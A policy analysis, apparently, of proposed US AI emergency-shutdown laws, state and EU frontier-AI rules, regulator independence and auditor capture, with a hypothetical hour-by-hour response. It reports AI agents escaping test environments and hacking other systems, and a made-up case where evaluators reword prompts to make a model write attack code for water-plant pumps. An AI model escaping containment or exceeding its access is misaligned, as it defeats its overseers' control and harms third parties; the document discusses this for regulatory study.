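The AI Kill Switch Act has more serious gaps. An order under it would have no end date, and the secretary would not have to say what the developer must do to get it lifted. He could act only after an incident, so the bill would not have covered the Fable bypass. The bill does address the danger of a shutdown itself by requiring the secretary, when he writes the rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving customers to an earlier version.

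### Thresholds and emergencies

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act would both reserve emergency action for catastrophes. Cimino said Anthropic took its threshold from California law. The Hugging Face break-in might not have met it, because nobody has reported deaths or anything like $1 billion in damage. In that case, officials would have had to argue that the same agents could soon do something much worse. The break-in would still count as a loss of control under the FRONTIER Act, and the developer would have to report it to Commerce within 72 hours. That deadline would run from when the developer had good reason to believe the break-in had happened, even if that was well after the event.

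The bill also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Officials could raise that number by regulation but could not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law will not cover those models until Congress amends it. Letting officials raise or lower the threshold after public comment would keep the law current without letting them suddenly change it to target a particular developer.

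Time limits can also be weak if officials can renew an order. Under the Federal Power Act, the Energy Department can order a power plant to keep running in an emergency. In 2025 it used this power to keep open plants that their owners had planned to close, and it renewed its 90-day order for a coal plant in Michigan more than once. *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026), a paper from Harvard Law School's energy programme, finds that these orders differ sharply from past practice and that their legal basis is doubtful. The president had encouraged such orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes his April 2025 order telling the department to speed up its emergency procedures.

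A commerce secretary could renew an order against an AI developer in the same way. The FRONTIER Act would at least require the secretary to publish each renewal, and the developer could challenge it in court.

### What states and the EU can already do

While Congress debates emergency powers, states have mostly required developers to disclose what they are doing. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require them to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These duties are predictable because they do not depend on whether an official is alarmed by a particular model, but a 15-day reporting deadline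 does little to stop an imminent attack.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting rules on developers for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names all three state laws as targets. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the broader draft behind the bill the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it was harmful overall because of its effect on state laws. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would go further and stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

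In June, Anthropic said that state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposals (Quartz, 2026). Critics of the draft doubt that it meets that test, because evaluators could certify themselves and Commerce could never set standards for them. But Hashim, one of those critics, says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security and on models that escape control.

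The EU already has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). The AI Act also lets the Commission begin with a structured discussion and accept binding commitments from the developer, which suits a dispute lasting months better than an emergency.

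According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026) reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such tests. The Commission could reply that the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but it is uncertain whether an accidental escape counts as such testing. American officials may suspect Brussels of targeting foreign competitors, since the largest developers are American. Published reasons and a right of appeal would make that suspicion easier to check.

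### Would an independent agency help?

Rasser wants Congress to create an agency whose leaders serve fixed, staggered terms. It would review models for 30 days before release and have the 72-hour emergency procedure in the table. He accepts that nobody can fully test a model in 72 hours, so the agency would only check a specific claim against what it had learned in the earlier review.

He would build it around CAISI, which he says has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the White House had told Congress earlier in 2026 that it must "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". By May, Rasser says, the president's economic adviser Kevin Hassett was comparing a possible review of models to the approval of medicines.

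The drug and aviation regulators are less independent than many people assume, since both belong to departments whose secretaries the president can dismiss. They are still fairly predictable, because a drug company knows what kind of trial it must run and roughly how long the review will take, whoever is in charge. An AI agency could not fully copy this, because no test for models is as well established as a clinical trial.

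The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has more formal protection. Its five members serve staggered terms, and by law a president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025 without giving any of these reasons.

The Supreme Court has been weakening these protections. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of a powerful agency from dismissal. In *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), it let Trump keep members of two boards out of office while they sued, reasoning that a president may generally remove officials who use executive power on his behalf. That September, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, it let him keep a federal trade commissioner out of office as well, and agreed to reconsider the 1935 precedent that protected such commissioners. The Court has suggested that the Federal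 Reserve is different because of its unusual structure and history, which a new AI agency would not share.

Congress should not rely on job security alone to protect an AI agency from politics. A president who dismisses the agency's head still has to follow a statute that requires published criteria, a signed technical finding and a deadline.

### Who checks the evaluators?

An agency that resists the president may still give in to the companies it regulates. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Most other countries grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Foreign and state regulators cost developers money by asking for similar paperwork, but they can act when a national regulator has become too close to its industry.

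AI regulators would depend heavily on outside evaluators, and under the FRONTIER Act the largest developers would choose and hire their own. The evaluators would need a licence from the Commerce Department, which could revoke it if they lost their independence or approved unsafe models. Anthropic's draft has no licensing, and Bullock predicts that evaluators would then compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price.

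*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that suggests he is right to worry. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms often reported illegal emissions as legal. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False passes fell by about 80 per cent, and the factories polluted less. A licence alone would not reproduce this result. Commerce could charge every developer a fee and assign the evaluators itself, but there are so few qualified evaluators that the assignment could hardly be random.

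Rasser prefers public money to industry fees, and would limit how soon officials could go to work for a developer. He argues that the present system is already open to capture because a chief executive with a cabinet secretary's phone number can get a competitor's product shut down. Amazon fits this argument less well than the other companies that called officials in June, because it is a large investor in Anthropic.

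### An urgent flaw, hour by hour

In this example, the FRONTIER Act is law, and a developer called Rowan sells a model that millions of people use. On a Monday morning, Rowan's licensed evaluator finds a way to make the model write code that attacks the pumps at water plants.

| Time | Who acts | Decision | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The evaluator | It treats the flaw as an imminent catastrophic risk | The code worked on a copy of a pump controller in 12 of 20 attempts |
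| 1 p.m. | The evaluator | It refers the case to the commerce secretary; the law allows it 72 hours | Its prompts, the code and a list of plants that use the controller |
| 6 p.m. | The secretary, after consulting the under secretary for AI security | He gives Rowan six hours to respond and repair the flaw | Government testers succeed in 11 of 20 attempts; two rival models fail every time |
| Midnight | Rowan | It blocks the original wording and asks for three more days | Testers reword the request and still succeed in 4 of 20 attempts |
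| Tuesday, 2 a.m. | The secretary | He bars unverified customers from using the model for work on industrial controls; everything else stays on | His preliminary determination, with the test results |
| By Friday, 2 a.m. | The secretary | He sends the order to Congress | The order and its preliminary basis |
| The next Monday | Rowan | It asks him to lift the order; he has 14 days to answer | A new filter stops all 1,000 test attempts, the standard set in the order |

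The restriction takes effect 17 hours after the discovery. Rowan knows what to repair, and an office worker writing a letter in Toronto notices nothing. The secretary also learns from the comparison with rival models whether Rowan's model gives attackers anything they don't already have.

The example depends on a careful secretary. The law would not require him to repeat the test before a provisional order, or to choose the narrowest remedy. He could read the referral at 1 p.m., write that there was no time for notice, and shut Rowan down worldwide at 1:05. The under secretary could object, but the secretary appoints her and does not need her consent.

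It also depends on the evaluator finding the flaw. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident covers stolen weights, actual harm, loss of control and some kinds of deception by a model, but not a bypass that nobody has yet used. If Rowan's own engineers had found the flaw, the 72-hour reporting rule would probably not have applied.

Rowan could ask for a hearing within ten days. The secretary would have to show it all the information he had relied on and prove that adequate evidence supported the order. But the secretary would have 30 days to decide, and he could choose the hearing officer. Courts normally could not review the order until he made it final, so a shutdown as long as the one in June could begin and end before a judge could review it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. That exception may not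 help a developer who says the secretary used a valid law to punish a critic.

Aviation law has a quicker check. When the Federal Aviation Administration revokes a pilot's or airline's certificate with immediate effect, the holder has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to review whether there is really an emergency. The board must answer within five days. The AI Kill Switch Act has the same two deadlines, but the developer must appeal to the secretary who issued the order, and the appeal fails if he does not answer. Congress could instead have a judge decide, assisted by technical experts with security clearances. The secretary could still act immediately, because his order would stay in force during the review.
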